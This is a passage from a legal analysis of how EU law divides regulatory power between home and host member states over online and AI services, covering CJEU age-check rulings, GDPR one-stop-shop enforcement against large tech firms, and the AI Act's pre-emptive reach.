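In an urgent case, the host state can act before notifying the Commission and the home state, but it must then notify both as soon as possible and explain why it could not wait. A state need not notify the Commission of criminal investigations, but *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2025) notes that these must still meet the first three conditions.

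If the host state skips the required procedural steps, it cannot enforce the measure against the provider, as Osborne Clarke's *CJEU Grand Chamber clarifies the 'coordinated field' and hosting liability* (2026) explains. In 2019, for example, the CJEU held that France could not enforce its licensing law for estate agents against Airbnb's Irish subsidiary because France had never notified the law.

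Two features of the directive limit what a company gains by choosing a lenient home state. Article 3 protects only providers established in a member state, so an American company that serves Europe from the United States cannot rely on it. According to the preamble, a host state may also still act against a company that directs all or most of its business to that state but set up in another to evade its law. A chatbot company serving 27 countries from A would rarely fit that description, even if it chose A for its weak rules.

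### Why general laws fail

In 2021 Austria required domestic and foreign communication platforms to set up systems for reporting and checking potentially illegal content, and to publish regular reports. The maximum fine was €10 million, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that a member state may not subject a communication platform* (2023). Google, Meta and TikTok objected that their European companies were established in Ireland.

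In *Google Ireland* (2023), the Court held that "a given information society service" could not mean a whole category of services. The CJEU's *Combating illegal content on the Internet* (2023) says that a member state may not subject a platform from another member state to "general and abstract obligations". Part of the Court's reasoning was that Austria had to ask the home state to act before acting itself, and it could not do that for an open-ended class of companies it had not identified. The Court was also concerned that a platform would otherwise have to follow the law of every country it served, which the directive was meant to prevent.

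Italy's milder measures required online intermediaries and search engines to join a register, report regularly to an authority and pay a contribution, with penalties for those that did not, according to the CJEU's *Advocate General Szpunar* (2024). Italy presented these duties as a way to apply an EU regulation on how platforms treat the businesses that sell through them. In May 2024, in cases brought by Airbnb, Amazon and others, the Court ruled that Italy could not impose these duties, even registration, on companies established in other member states. The duties were general, and fairness to business users was not among the aims in Article 3(4).

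### Age checks and police checks in the Grand Chamber

On 16 June 2026 the Grand Chamber, the Court's fifteen-judge panel for more important cases, decided two French cases together. This time France relied on child protection and policing, which were harder aims to dismiss.

Under the French Criminal Code, anyone who distributes pornography that a minor is likely to see risks three years in prison and a €75,000 fine. A 2020 law added that a site commits the offence even if the minor has clicked a button claiming to be 18. It also let the president of Arcom, the French media regulator, send a site a formal notice to keep minors out. If the site did not comply within 15 days, Arcom could ask a Paris court to order the site blocked and removed from search results. WebGroup Czech Republic and NKL Associates, two Prague companies that run pornographic sites, received such notices and asked the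 Conseil d'État to annul the decree under which they were sent.

Coyote System runs a navigation app on which drivers warn each other about police checks. French authorities can order such apps to hide these warnings around a checkpoint, for up to two hours for alcohol and drug tests and up to twelve for operations such as a search for a wanted person. Coyote is French, so it could not normally rely on Article 3. But the Conseil d'État reviews a decree in the abstract, so Coyote could argue that the decree was unlawful because it also applied to foreign providers.

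France argued that neither measure belonged in the coordinated field, which it said covered only subjects on which the directive sets common rules, such as electronic contracts. Szpunar, who advised the Court as Advocate General, replied that the home-state rule is needed most where no common rules exist, because that is where national laws differ.

France also argued that criminal law was a matter for each state on its own territory. If Czech law governed what a Prague company showed to French children, the same act could be a crime in a French shop but lawful online in France. Szpunar sympathised with the point about territory but gave three reasons for rejecting the conclusion. The directive's list of excluded subjects does not include criminal law. Article 3(4) allows exceptions for prosecuting crimes, which would be unnecessary if criminal law were outside the rule. Excluding criminal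 law would also let a state avoid the directive by attaching a criminal penalty to whatever it wanted to require.

The Court agreed that criminal law and public-safety rules can fall within the field, depending on what they regulate. An age check governs access to a website, and a ban on showing certain warnings limits what a navigation app can do. Both are requirements for running an online service, although one comes from the Criminal Code and the other from the Highway Code.

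This meant France could not apply its general prohibition directly to the Czech companies. But the Court treated Arcom's formal notices differently, because each was addressed to a named company about its own service. The orders to navigation apps could be allowed for the same reason. According to the CJEU's *Information society services* (2026), a state may base such individual decisions on national legislation. A host state can therefore write a general law for its own companies and apply the same standard to a foreign company by individual order.

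The Conseil d'État still had to check whether France had asked the Czech Republic to act, and whether it had notified that state and the Commission before sending the notices. If France had done neither and could not show urgency, the notices would not bind the companies. For the navigation apps, the court also had to check that the orders were proportionate.

Lausson (2026), in *Pornhub, Xvideos, xHamster*, called the ruling a major victory for Paris that shook the country-of-origin principle. Osborne Clarke thinks the principle remains the cornerstone of the directive. Osborne Clarke's view fits the ruling's reasoning better, since France lost every argument for escaping Article 3 and succeeded only under the article's exception. That exception may still be enough for a regulator that wants age checks on a particular site.

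The judgment also dealt with liability for what users post. The directive exempted companies that merely store other people's content, as long as they neither knew of nor controlled it. The Court held that a company controls the content if its algorithm does more than sort it and decides under what conditions, and in what order of priority, others see it. The company then loses the exemption even if no employee has read the posts. The Digital Services Act (DSA) has since replaced the exemption with a similar one, and Osborne Clarke doubts that the holding automatically applies to the new one.

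### Age checks for the companion chatbot

Suppose country B wants companion apps to verify that their users are adults, and country A does not require this. B can pass a general law that covers companies established in B or outside the EU. It can use that law against a company established in A only as the basis for a decision addressed to that company.

France rebuilt its own system in this way in 2024. The new age-check rules apply automatically to sites established in France or outside the EU, while ministers have to extend them by order to services in other member states, as the Conseil d'État explains. An order of 26 February 2025 did so for 17 of them. B could copy that design and then proceed as follows:

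1. Identify the app and its home state, and collect evidence that minors in B use it and that it harms them or puts them at serious risk.
2. Ask A to make the company introduce age checks, and give A a reasonable time to respond.
3. If A refuses or does too little, notify A and the Commission of the planned decision.
4. Address the decision to the company, and enforce it through fines or blocking if the company does not comply.

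A could reply that its company has broken none of A's laws. That reply would not be decisive, because the test in Article 3(4) is whether the home state took adequate measures, and a state can fail that test without neglecting its own law. Szpunar's opinion supports B. He considers that a home state must protect minors in other member states as well as its own, and that the host state can use the exception if that protection is deficient.

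The hardest part for B may be providing the evidence required in the first step. General concern about AI companions would not show that this app endangers minors. B would have a better case if it could point to sexual content in the app or to conversations in which the app encouraged children to harm themselves. If B also wanted to limit emotional dependence among adults, it could rely on public health or on consumer protection, which is not an available ground under the Services Directive.

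B might instead regulate people on its own territory. In summer 2026 the French parliament passed a law that, according to the French government's *Observations du Gouvernement* (2026), prohibits children under 15 from using social media. Opposition members of parliament challenged the law before the Conseil constitutionnel in July. A ban addressed to children does not formally impose a duty on a platform in Ireland, but it needs the platform's help to work. If France compelled that help through a general national rule, it would be in the same position as Austria in *Google Ireland*.

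This assumes that the chatbot is an information society service. A subscription app almost certainly is one, and so is the CV-ranking tool if its developer provides it to employers over the internet. The status of other AI products is less clear, and the main guidance comes from two cases about platforms. In 2017 the CJEU held that Uber's app was part of a transport service, because Uber had a decisive influence over the drivers and their conditions. In 2019 it held that Airbnb did provide an information society service, because Airbnb did not set the rents and its listings were separable from the accommodation.

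By analogy, the app for ordering a driverless taxi would probably count as transport. A therapy service in which a psychologist sees patients in person and uses a chatbot between appointments may or may not count as an information society service, depending on which part patients mainly pay for. A companion that runs entirely on the user's phone is also hard to classify, because the download is electronic and made on request but no provider takes part in the later conversations. If the product is not an information society service, Article 3 does not protect it, and B is again subject to the Treaty freedoms or another EU law.

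### What the DSA and the audiovisual directive change

The DSA, a regulation that has applied in full since February 2024, sets common duties for companies that transmit or store other people's content. Online platforms that minors can use must ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. The regulation keeps Article 3 of the E-Commerce Directive in force, but its preamble states that member states should not add their own requirements on matters the regulation covers. B would therefore have less room to legislate for a platform than for a service outside the DSA.

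Enforcement is also different. The home state's authority supervises most platforms, but the Commission alone enforces the additional duties of those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a lenient home state cannot shield them from those duties. Agence Europe's *Four pornographic content platforms subject to formal investigation by European Commission* reports that on 26 March 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos had failed to protect minors sufficiently.

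The publisher of XVideos has relied on this division of powers against France, arguing before the Tribunal administratif de Paris that only the Commission may order age checks on very large platforms. The June judgment does not settle that argument, because it concerned an older French law and was based on the two directives. If the courts accept the argument, a host state will lose its own means of acting against the largest platforms, though the Commission will still be able to act.

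Most companion chatbots probably fall outside the DSA's rules for platforms, because they generate their own replies and show them only to the person chatting. An app that lets people publish characters for others to use may be a platform for that part of its service. In that case, B's authority could ask A's authority to investigate, and A's would have two months to reply. If A's authority did not reply, the board of national authorities could refer the matter to the Commission.

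The Audiovisual Media Services Directive covers television, streaming and video-sharing platforms. Under Article 28b, the home state must ensure that video-sharing platforms protect minors from harmful videos, with the strictest access controls for the most harmful. The measures it lists include age verification. This duty is a minimum, and a home state may set stricter rules for its own platforms. If a platform falls short, a 2024 EU regulation allows the host state's regulator to ask its counterpart in the home state to enforce the duty. If that fails, the host state has to return to Article 3(4).

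This common duty helped France in June. According to the CJEU's digest of the judgment, an age-check order must be regarded as proportionate if the site has not taken the appropriate measures under Article 28b. Baker McKenzie (2026) therefore warns companies that breaching the audiovisual directive makes a host-state exception more likely to apply. Article 28b does not cover a chatbot that only writes text, because it hosts no videos, so B would have to prove for itself that the age check was proportionate. B's order might also conflict with the AI Act.

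### One home law or national child protection

Supporters of the home-state rule argue that the online single market depends on it, because few start-ups could afford to follow 27 sets of rules. Wery calls Article 3 the keystone of the system and fears that each national exception will invite others. Szpunar adds that the member states agreed how to divide responsibility for minors. If each state could set that agreement aside whenever it thought fundamental rights required more protection, the states would stop trusting one another's supervision.

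When the Conseil d'État (2024) referred the pornography case to the EU Court of Justice, it described young minors' growing exposure to such material and the harm to their psychological development. It asked whether a host state could protect children effectively with measures against one service at a time. A child who finds one site blocked can open another. The regulator has to build a file on each site, while the companies can go to court and new sites appear.

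The defenders' best answer to France is that the exception can work. Arcom's *Protection of persons under 18 online* (2025) says that on 11 June 2025 the regulator wrote to five sites established in other EU countries, and that by 4 August it had sent them formal notices. By 28 August, six months after the ministerial order, six of the sites it named had complied, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Regulatory Authority for Audiovisual and Digital Communication announced compliance*. France had also covered 17 services in a single order, so an individual measure need not mean a separate decree for every site.

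The same episode also supports the critics. In June 2025 a Paris judge suspended the order, partly because of serious doubt that France had followed the Article 3(4) procedure. The Conseil d'État reinstated it on 15 July, but only because Hammy Media, the company challenging it, had not shown urgency (Conseil d'État, *Pornographic websites*). *Coup dur pour Pornhub* (Musset, 2026) reported on 8 June 2026 that the Paris administrative court had rejected challenges by Pornhub's owner, Aylo. By then almost six years had passed since the 2020 law.

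Boero (2026) reports in *Sites pornographiques* that Arcom announced action against 31 more sites on 29 July 2026, bringing the total to 66. Satellifacts' *Arcom : 31 sites pornographiques dans le viseur du régulateur* (2026) adds that the regulator was using its powers under both French law and the DSA. This suggests that a determined regulator with a large staff can deal with dozens of services. It is weaker evidence that a small member state could do the same, or that enforcement could keep up in a market where a developer can release a new companion app in a week.

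Critics can also question how much national age checks would harm the single market. A large platform can afford to adapt its service to each country, and many already do so for language, prices and copyright. Defenders of the country-of-origin rule would reply that small companies cannot, and that a host state's freedom to require age checks would also allow rules adopted for worse reasons. Hungary, for example, described its restrictions on content about homosexuality as child protection.

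Judging by the evidence from France, the exception is a reasonable tool against a few large services but a poor one against many small ones. A common EU rule would help in both cases, and the proposed EU KIDS Act would provide one for companion apps that minors can use. Until such a rule applies, a companion app from country A can reach children in country B without age checks for as long as B takes to complete the procedure against it.

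## The GDPR one-stop-shop: common rules enforced by the home state

The E-Commerce Directive leaves out data protection, which has its own EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR has applied since May 2018 and sets largely the same rules on personal data for all member states and for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. A company therefore gains little from the wording of its home state's law. But it can choose its supervisor, because under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" system a single national authority takes the lead on a company's cross-border use of data.

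Developers may train AI models on people's posts or conversations, and the finished product processes whatever its users type. The GDPR requires a legal basis for each use, such as the person's consent or a "legitimate interest" of the company that people's rights and interests do not outweigh.

### How a company gets a lead authority

A company's lead supervisory authority is the one in the EU country where it has its main establishment. The main establishment is normally the company's central administration in the EU. If a different EU office decides why and how the company uses personal data, and has the power to have those decisions carried out, that office counts instead.

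A nominal office in a member state does not make that state's regulator the company's lead authority. In January 2019 the French authority fined Google €50 million without going through the Irish authority, because Google's Irish office did not yet have decision-making power over the processing in question. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the heads of the national authorities, took the same approach in a general opinion. If a company makes all its decisions about the processing outside the EU, it has no main establishment and no lead authority, even if it has a European headquarters.

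Such a company can face separate proceedings in every country where it has users, so it has good reason to give an EU office real power. Many of the largest technology companies have done so in Ireland, partly for tax reasons. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has received 2,189 cross-border complaints under the GDPR and was the lead authority for 88% of them, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). People had lodged two thirds of those with an authority in another country.

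The one-stop-shop matters less for the tool that ranks job applicants. An employer in state B that uses the tool decides why and how to process the applicants' data, so it has its own duties under the GDPR. If the employer operates only in B, B's authority supervises it and can order it to stop the processing, wherever the developer is established.

### From a complaint to a final decision

Suppose the company behind the companion chatbot has its main establishment in state A and trains its next model on subscribers' conversations. A subscriber in B complains to B's authority. The case would then proceed as follows:

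1. B's authority informs A's authority, which takes the lead under Article 56. B can ask to keep a case that substantially affects people only in B, but A's authority has three weeks to decide whether to take it anyway.
2. A's authority investigates. It chooses which questions to examine, and it may settle the complaint between the subscriber and the company. The GDPR sets no deadline for this stage.
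3. Under Article 60, A's authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. They have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection". If none does, the draft binds them all.
4. If A's authority does not accept an objection, the Board settles the dispute under Article 65. It needs a two-thirds majority at first, and a simple majority if it has not reached one after a month or two.
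5. A's authority issues the final decision, following the Board's ruling. The company can appeal in A's courts.

A lenient lead authority can be overruled only at the fourth stage. Until it produces a draft, the other authorities have nothing to object to, so it can decide the outcome by not acting on a complaint, settling it, or investigating a minor question instead of the main one. After the fifth stage, the result depends on how quickly A's courts rule and whether they suspend the decision in the meantime.

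Delays in enforcement matter more for AI training than for most uses of data. A company can stop showing personalised advertisements on the day an authority tells it to, but once it has trained a model on someone's conversations, removing their influence is technically difficult and may require retraining the model.

### When a host authority can act alone

In 2015 the Belgian authority sued Facebook for tracking people across other websites, including people who had no Facebook account. After the GDPR took effect, Facebook argued that only Ireland could pursue the case. The CJEU largely agreed in *Facebook Belgium* (C-645/19) in June 2021, holding that a non-lead authority can go to court over cross-border processing only if the GDPR gives it the power to act and it follows the cooperation procedure. The Court added that the lead authority may not ignore the others' views. If the lead fails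 to answer a formal request for assistance within a month, the requesting authority may adopt provisional measures in its own country.

The main exception is Article 66, which lets a host authority take immediate measures in exceptional circumstances to protect people on its own territory. These measures can last up to three months. The authority can also ask the Board to order final measures urgently, and the Board decides by simple majority within two weeks.

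Host authorities have had mixed results with the urgency procedure. In May 2021 Hamburg's authority banned Facebook from using the data of German WhatsApp users for its own purposes. The Board refused to extend the ban, finding neither the infringement nor the urgency sufficiently proven, and asked Ireland to look into the matter. In July 2023 Norway temporarily banned Meta, Facebook's parent company, from using people's behaviour on its platforms to target advertisements at them without consent, and added a fine of one million kroner (roughly €90,000) a day. This time the Board backed the host authority, and in October it told Ireland to impose a ban across the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

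B could therefore stop the chatbot company for three months from training on conversations with B's residents. To stop the training permanently, B would need the support of A or of most other authorities.

### Ireland's draft fines and the Board's increases

In May 2021 the European Parliament called on the Commission to bring infringement proceedings against Ireland for failing to enforce the GDPR properly. The Commission has not done so. The best evidence for Parliament's complaint comes from cases where both the Irish draft and the final decision are known, because the drafts show what Ireland would have done without the other authorities.

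| Case and year of final decision | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, information given to users (2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, advertising (2023) | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Instagram, advertising (2023) | €18–23 million | €180 million |
| Facebook, data transfers to the US (2023) | None | €1.2 billion |

In the WhatsApp case, the Board also made Ireland find additional infringements and shortened the time for compliance from six months to three. In the advertising cases, the disagreement was about the law. Ireland's drafts accepted that Meta could, in principle, base personalised advertising on its contract with users, without their consent. Ireland proposed to fine Meta only for explaining this badly. The Board rejected the contract argument in December 2022. Seven months later, in a German case, the CJEU took a similarly narrow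 view of when a contract can justify such advertising, which suggests that the Board had the better reading. If no other authority had objected, Ireland's reading would have applied to Meta's users throughout the EU.

In the case about transfers to the United States, the Irish authority proposed an order to suspend the transfers, which is a more severe measure than a fine. It thought that adding a fine would be disproportionate. So the lack of a fine does not by itself prove that the authority was lenient.

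The Board intervened late in each case. Noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed the advertising complaints on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, and the final decisions came in January 2023. The WhatsApp inquiry began in December 2018, and the draft decision took two years, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026).

### The Irish authority's caseload and its defence

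By the end of 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission had concluded 79% of the cross-border complaints it led. But it received 315 that year and concluded 208, so the backlog grew. Of the 208, 163 ended in an amicable settlement. A settlement can be the best result for a person who only wanted a copy of their data, but it doesn't establish whether the company broke the law or how it must treat everyone else. The authority also had 53 cross-border inquiries open, the same number the law firm William Fry gives for the end of 2024. One of them concerns a request a Facebook user made in 2018. That inquiry reached a preliminary draft in October 2025, and Meta went to court over the draft two months later.

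The Irish authority replies mainly by pointing to its fines, which total €4.04 billion since May 2018. It calculated that it had imposed two thirds of all GDPR fines in Europe in 2022. But a high share is to be expected, because Ireland supervises many of the companies that can incur the largest fines. The Board's increases also account for about €1.7 billion of the total, even assuming Ireland would have chosen the highest figure in each draft.

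The Irish authority's second argument is stronger. Since 2023 the other authorities have mostly accepted its large decisions, including fines of €310 million for LinkedIn in 2024 and €530 million for TikTok in 2025. Either it has become stricter or it now anticipates what the Board would demand, but the effect on users is the same. The criticism that it weakened enforcement therefore fits its decisions up to early 2023 better than later ones. It is still slow, although it is not responsible for all of the delay.

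Much of the delay now comes after the decision. An Irish court must confirm each fine before the authority can collect it, and companies usually appeal. In 2025 the authority imposed €530.8 million in fines and collected €125,000, all of it from a public education body in Dublin. That December, seven and a half years after the GDPR took effect, the High Court was still hearing arguments about what kind of appeal a fined company may bring and whether it can introduce new evidence.

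TikTok's fine came with an order to stop transferring European users' data to China unless the company complied with the GDPR within six months. TikTok told the High Court that the order would mean relocating thousands of staff and spending billions of dollars. In November 2025 the court suspended the order until it could hear the appeal. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026) reported at the end of June that the authority was reconsidering the ban. Courts in a strict authority's own country can delay its decisions for years, and the Board has no power over those courts.

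### Two court rulings on the Board's powers

In December 2022 the Board overruled Ireland on Meta's advertising and ordered it to open a new investigation into whether Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp had used sensitive data, such as information about health or political opinions. Ireland refused and sued. It objected that the Board "does not have a general supervision role akin to national courts", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

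The EU's General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, ruled against Ireland in January 2025. McCann FitzGerald's *General Court Upholds Broader Role for EDPB in OSS System* explains that the Board may require a lead authority to broaden its investigation. An objection to a draft can therefore address what the lead authority left out as well as what it decided. This removes one way a lenient authority could settle a case, but the safeguard applies only after that authority has circulated a draft, and the same authority still carries out the additional investigation. The lawsuit alone took two years in this case.

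The second ruling helps companies. WhatsApp had asked the EU courts to annul the Board's decision in its case, but the General Court refused to hear the challenge because it held that WhatsApp could only challenge Ireland's final decision before an Irish court. On 10 February 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union reversed the General Court. It held that WhatsApp could challenge the Board's decision because that decision bound Ireland unconditionally and directly affected the company. The judges did not decide whether WhatsApp had broken the law or whether the fine was too high. They sent those questions back to the General Court, which left the case unresolved more than seven years after the inquiry began.

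The judgment makes the process of overruling a lead authority fairer, since a company can now contest the reasoning that decided its case. It may also make the process slower, because a company can challenge the Board's decision in Luxembourg and the national decision at home, then ask one court to wait for the other. In a separate case, Meta had already asked the Irish High Court to wait for the outcome of WhatsApp's lawsuit. The High Court agreed, but the Court of Appeal overturned that decision in May 2025.

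### Italy's actions against ChatGPT, Replika and DeepSeek

OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, so Italy did not have to involve a lead authority. It ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data because the company had not told people how it used their data, had no evident legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy. It restored the service on 28 April, after publishing more information, creating a form for Europeans to object to the use of their data for training, and asking Italian users to confirm their age. Some of those changes also benefited people in other countries, so in this case a strict host state influenced the rest of the bloc.

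In February 2024 OpenAI's Irish subsidiary became responsible for European users' data, and Ireland became the lead authority. Italy could still punish earlier infringements, and in December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. It referred any infringements that might be continuing to Ireland. OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has relied on discussions before launch. In February 2025, OpenAI told the commission that it planned to release ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and make bookings. The commission reviewed OpenAI's risk assessment and asked for a demonstration of the safeguards. It then recommended clearer explanations, including a warning to monitor the agent, and OpenAI added them before the product launched in July. The two countries' different methods don't prove that Ireland was more lenient, because Italy was dealing with a product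 already in use and Ireland with one still in preparation. But Ireland's recommendations mostly concerned what OpenAI told its users, while Italy had ordered the company to stop.

Italy's action against Replika is the closest real example to B's dispute over the companion chatbot. The Replika app offers a virtual friend or partner, and its American developer, Luka, had no EU establishment. In February 2023 the Italian authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In 2025 it fined the company €5 million for lacking a legal basis and an effective age check. If Luka had had its main establishment in state A, Italy would have needed A's cooperation or a case urgent enough for Article 66.

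The DeepSeek case shows the limits of a national authority acting alone. In January 2025 the Italian authority asked the Chinese developer what personal data its chatbot collected. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January, two days after announcing its questions, Italy ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. Italy could move quickly because DeepSeek had no lead authority, but the company also had no European office from which to collect a fine. In June 2025 Berlin's authority resorted to reporting the app to Apple and Google as illegal content.

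### Meta's AI training and the German response

In March 2024 Meta told the Irish authority that it planned to train its language model on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. Noyb filed complaints in 11 countries in June and asked the authorities there to use the urgency procedure. Meta then paused the plan. Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta's AI training model* credits the pause to the Irish authority, with support from Hamburg's.

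Ireland next asked the Board for a common position. As the Data Protection Commission (2024) explained, it wanted Europe-wide clarity on questions such as when an AI model counts as anonymous, and therefore falls outside the GDPR. The Board answered in December with Opinion 28/2024:

- A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify people from it or extract their data by querying it. Authorities have to assess this case by case.
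- A developer can rely on legitimate interest if it needs the data for a lawful purpose and people's rights do not outweigh that purpose. Whether people could have expected this use of their data is relevant, and so is an easy way to object.
- If a developer trained a model unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, this may also make its later use unlawful. An authority can go as far as ordering the developer to delete the model.

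The opinion set the same criteria for all authorities, and an authority that departs from them can be brought before the Board. But the opinion did not cover whether any particular company met them, so Ireland still had to judge Meta's plan first.

Meta submitted a revised plan in early 2025. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) consulted the other authorities and made recommendations, according to its *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025). In response, Meta gave users more notice, made the objection form easier to use and improved its data filtering. Training began on 27 May 2025. The DPC has since said that it neither approved the training nor found it compliant. It can therefore still act, but Meta was able to start without any decision on whether the training was lawful.

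In Germany, a consumer organisation from North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta's AI training. The one-stop-shop binds data protection authorities, not courts, so the judges could have disagreed with the Irish regulator. On 23 May they refused an injunction after a summary examination. heise's *Urgent decision* reports that they accepted Meta's legitimate interest and considered separate consent unnecessary, in line with the Irish assessment. noyb's *Meta AI* (2025) stressed that the ruling was only interim and that a full case could follow.

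Hamburg's authority had meanwhile begun an urgency procedure against Meta. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes the authority's commissioner as still critical after the judgment, but he told the court that Meta could lawfully use posts from after mid-2024, when users had been told of the plan, so the main dispute concerned older posts. A few days later his office dropped the procedure, saying that action for Germany alone was not the right instrument while the European authorities were planning a joint evaluation.

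Ireland's intervention delayed the training by almost a year, and a German court independently reached a similar conclusion, so these events don't fit a simple story of a lenient home state and strict hosts. However, Ireland never issued a draft decision on the plan, so the other authorities could comment but could not raise an Article 60 objection or vote in the Board on whether Meta's training was lawful.

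### X, LinkedIn and the informal approach

The Irish authority was more forceful with X. In August 2024 it asked the High Court to stop the company from using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. Within days, X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August, and in September it made the commitment permanent. In April 2025 the authority opened a formal inquiry into whether X's use of public posts for Grok was lawful, and it was still gathering information at the end of that year. It opened another inquiry in February 2026, after people used Grok to create sexualised images of real people, including children.

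The Irish authority returned to discussions when LinkedIn announced in March 2025 that it wanted to start training AI on its members' data in November. After the authority raised concerns, LinkedIn reduced the range of data, excluded some older material and added filters for sensitive content such as trade union pages. The Dutch authority publicly urged LinkedIn users to opt out, but as a host authority it could do little more without Article 66.

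The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this approach as a voluntary model that lets officials influence a product before it processes any data. The approach is now a large part of the authority's work. Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that the authority discussed about 180 AI products and services with companies between 2021 and 2025. By comparison, none of its ten final decisions in 2025 was about AI training.

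Early discussions between a regulator and a company suit AI training because they happen while the company can still remove data, but they depend on what it chooses to disclose. Companies can give wrong information in a formal inquiry too. TikTok told the inquiry into its Chinese transfers that it stored no European data in China, then admitted in April 2025 that it had stored some there. But a formal inquiry at least lets the regulator demand documents and inspect offices.

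The Irish authority took a firmer line on AI agents in late 2026. In November it asked X to stop training models on information that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about other people. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, citing Politico, reported that X had complied. On 4 December the authority announced that several companies had planned to train AI on private messages that their agents could read, but had promised not to. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) calls such training a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR. It also points out that the senders may not know that the recipient uses an agent.

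Those promises should protect people in every member state at once, which is the best argument for a single lead authority. They are harder to verify than an order because the authority named neither the companies nor the terms. They also do not settle the case of the companion chatbot, whose subscribers write to the company's own product rather than to a friend. A's authority might treat those conversations as equally private, but the Irish statement does not oblige it to.

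### What Regulation 2025/2518 changes from April 2027

The EU adopted Regulation 2025/2518, which entered into force on 1 January 2026, to speed up slow cases. McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* explains that differences between national procedures had hindered the one-stop-shop. For example, authorities disagreed about what a valid complaint must contain and when a company may see the file. The regulation replaces these differences with common rules.

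It also introduces a deadline for draft decisions, which lead authorities will normally have to produce within 15 months, with up to 12 more in complex cases. A shorter procedure for straightforward cases allows 12 months. Early in an investigation, the lead authority must send the others a summary of the main issues, so they can object to a narrow scope before it has spent years on the wrong question. In the Meta advertising cases, Ireland took more than three years to produce its drafts, and the dispute over sensitive data began only after that.

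The new rules will apply only to cross-border complaints lodged and investigations opened after 2 April 2027, according to the law firm Matheson. The first Grok inquiry and Ireland's existing backlog will continue under the old system.

Several causes of delay will remain. The deadlines don't apply to national courts, so a company can still spend years appealing against a fine or have an order suspended, as TikTok did. The deadlines also don't give an authority more staff. Ireland's had 295 employees at the end of 2025 to do all its domestic work and supervise the technology companies. An authority also still doesn't have to open an investigation on its own initiative. If A's authority handled the chatbot company's training plan through voluntary discussions, the 15 months would start only if somebody complained, and by then the company might already have trained the model.

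## What the AI Act leaves member states free to decide

Like the GDPR, the AI Act applies directly in every member state, but it governs the AI product itself rather than what a company does with personal data. State A can't excuse its developers from the Act's requirements, so it can't export weak AI rules in the most direct way. But state B can't freely add its own requirements either. Lawyers disagree about how much national lawmaking the Act displaced, and therefore about what B may still do about the companion chatbot and the applicant-ranking tool.

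### Why state A cannot undercut the Act

The Act's main legal basis is Article 114 TFEU, which allows the EU to replace differing national laws with common ones to make the internal market work better. Such laws need the approval of Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council, normally at least 55% of the governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so a single permissive government can't set or block the rules on its own.

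Article 114 does not give the EU a general power to regulate. In 2000 the CJEU annulled a directive against tobacco advertising because large parts of the ban did nothing to help trade or fair competition. The drafters of the AI Act therefore had a legal reason to present it as a market law. *The role of Article 114 TFEU in balancing fundamental rights* (2025) argues that the EU now uses the article not only to remove trade barriers but also to build protections, such as those for fundamental rights, into the market.

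Article 2 of the Act, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 2 Scope* (2024), covers any provider that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers deployers in the EU, and providers and deployers outside it if the system's output is used in the EU and affects people there. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *What is the EU AI Act?* gives the example of an employer that runs its recruitment from the UK, sifts applications with AI and accepts applicants from the EU. A developer therefore gains no exemption by moving to state A or leaving the EU. Where the Act sets a requirement, A can be more lenient than B only in enforcing it.

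### Whether the Act's silence is also a rule

The EU and its member states share the power to legislate for the internal market, but under Article 2(2) TFEU the states may use it only to the extent that the EU has not. Lawyers call the resulting loss of national power pre-emption. It can be narrow, overriding only national rules that conflict with EU rules, or broad, preventing states from legislating on a whole subject, even where EU law contains no rule.

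The Act has no rule against emotional dependence as such, so B's ban on the companion chatbot would not contradict it and could survive narrow pre-emption. The ban would fail if the Act bars national rules on the whole subject of AI systems.

*Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, a 2026 article in the *Common Market Law Review*, takes the broad view. It argues that the Act covers virtually all AI systems but places substantive duties on only a fraction of them. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. If states may not fill the gap, whatever the Act leaves unregulated is lawful in all 27 countries. The article concludes that the Act removes far more regulation, actual or potential, than it adds. It calls for politicians to debate the Act as the market-integration law it mainly is, without opposing harmonisation itself.

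On this view, the EU legislature sets the permissive standard, not state A. People in B would hardly notice the difference, since B would have to admit the same chatbots as A.

The wording of the Act supports this argument. Recital 1 bars member states from restricting the "development, marketing and use" of AI systems unless the Act authorises it. Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk, which suggests that legislators considered those systems and chose not to bind them.

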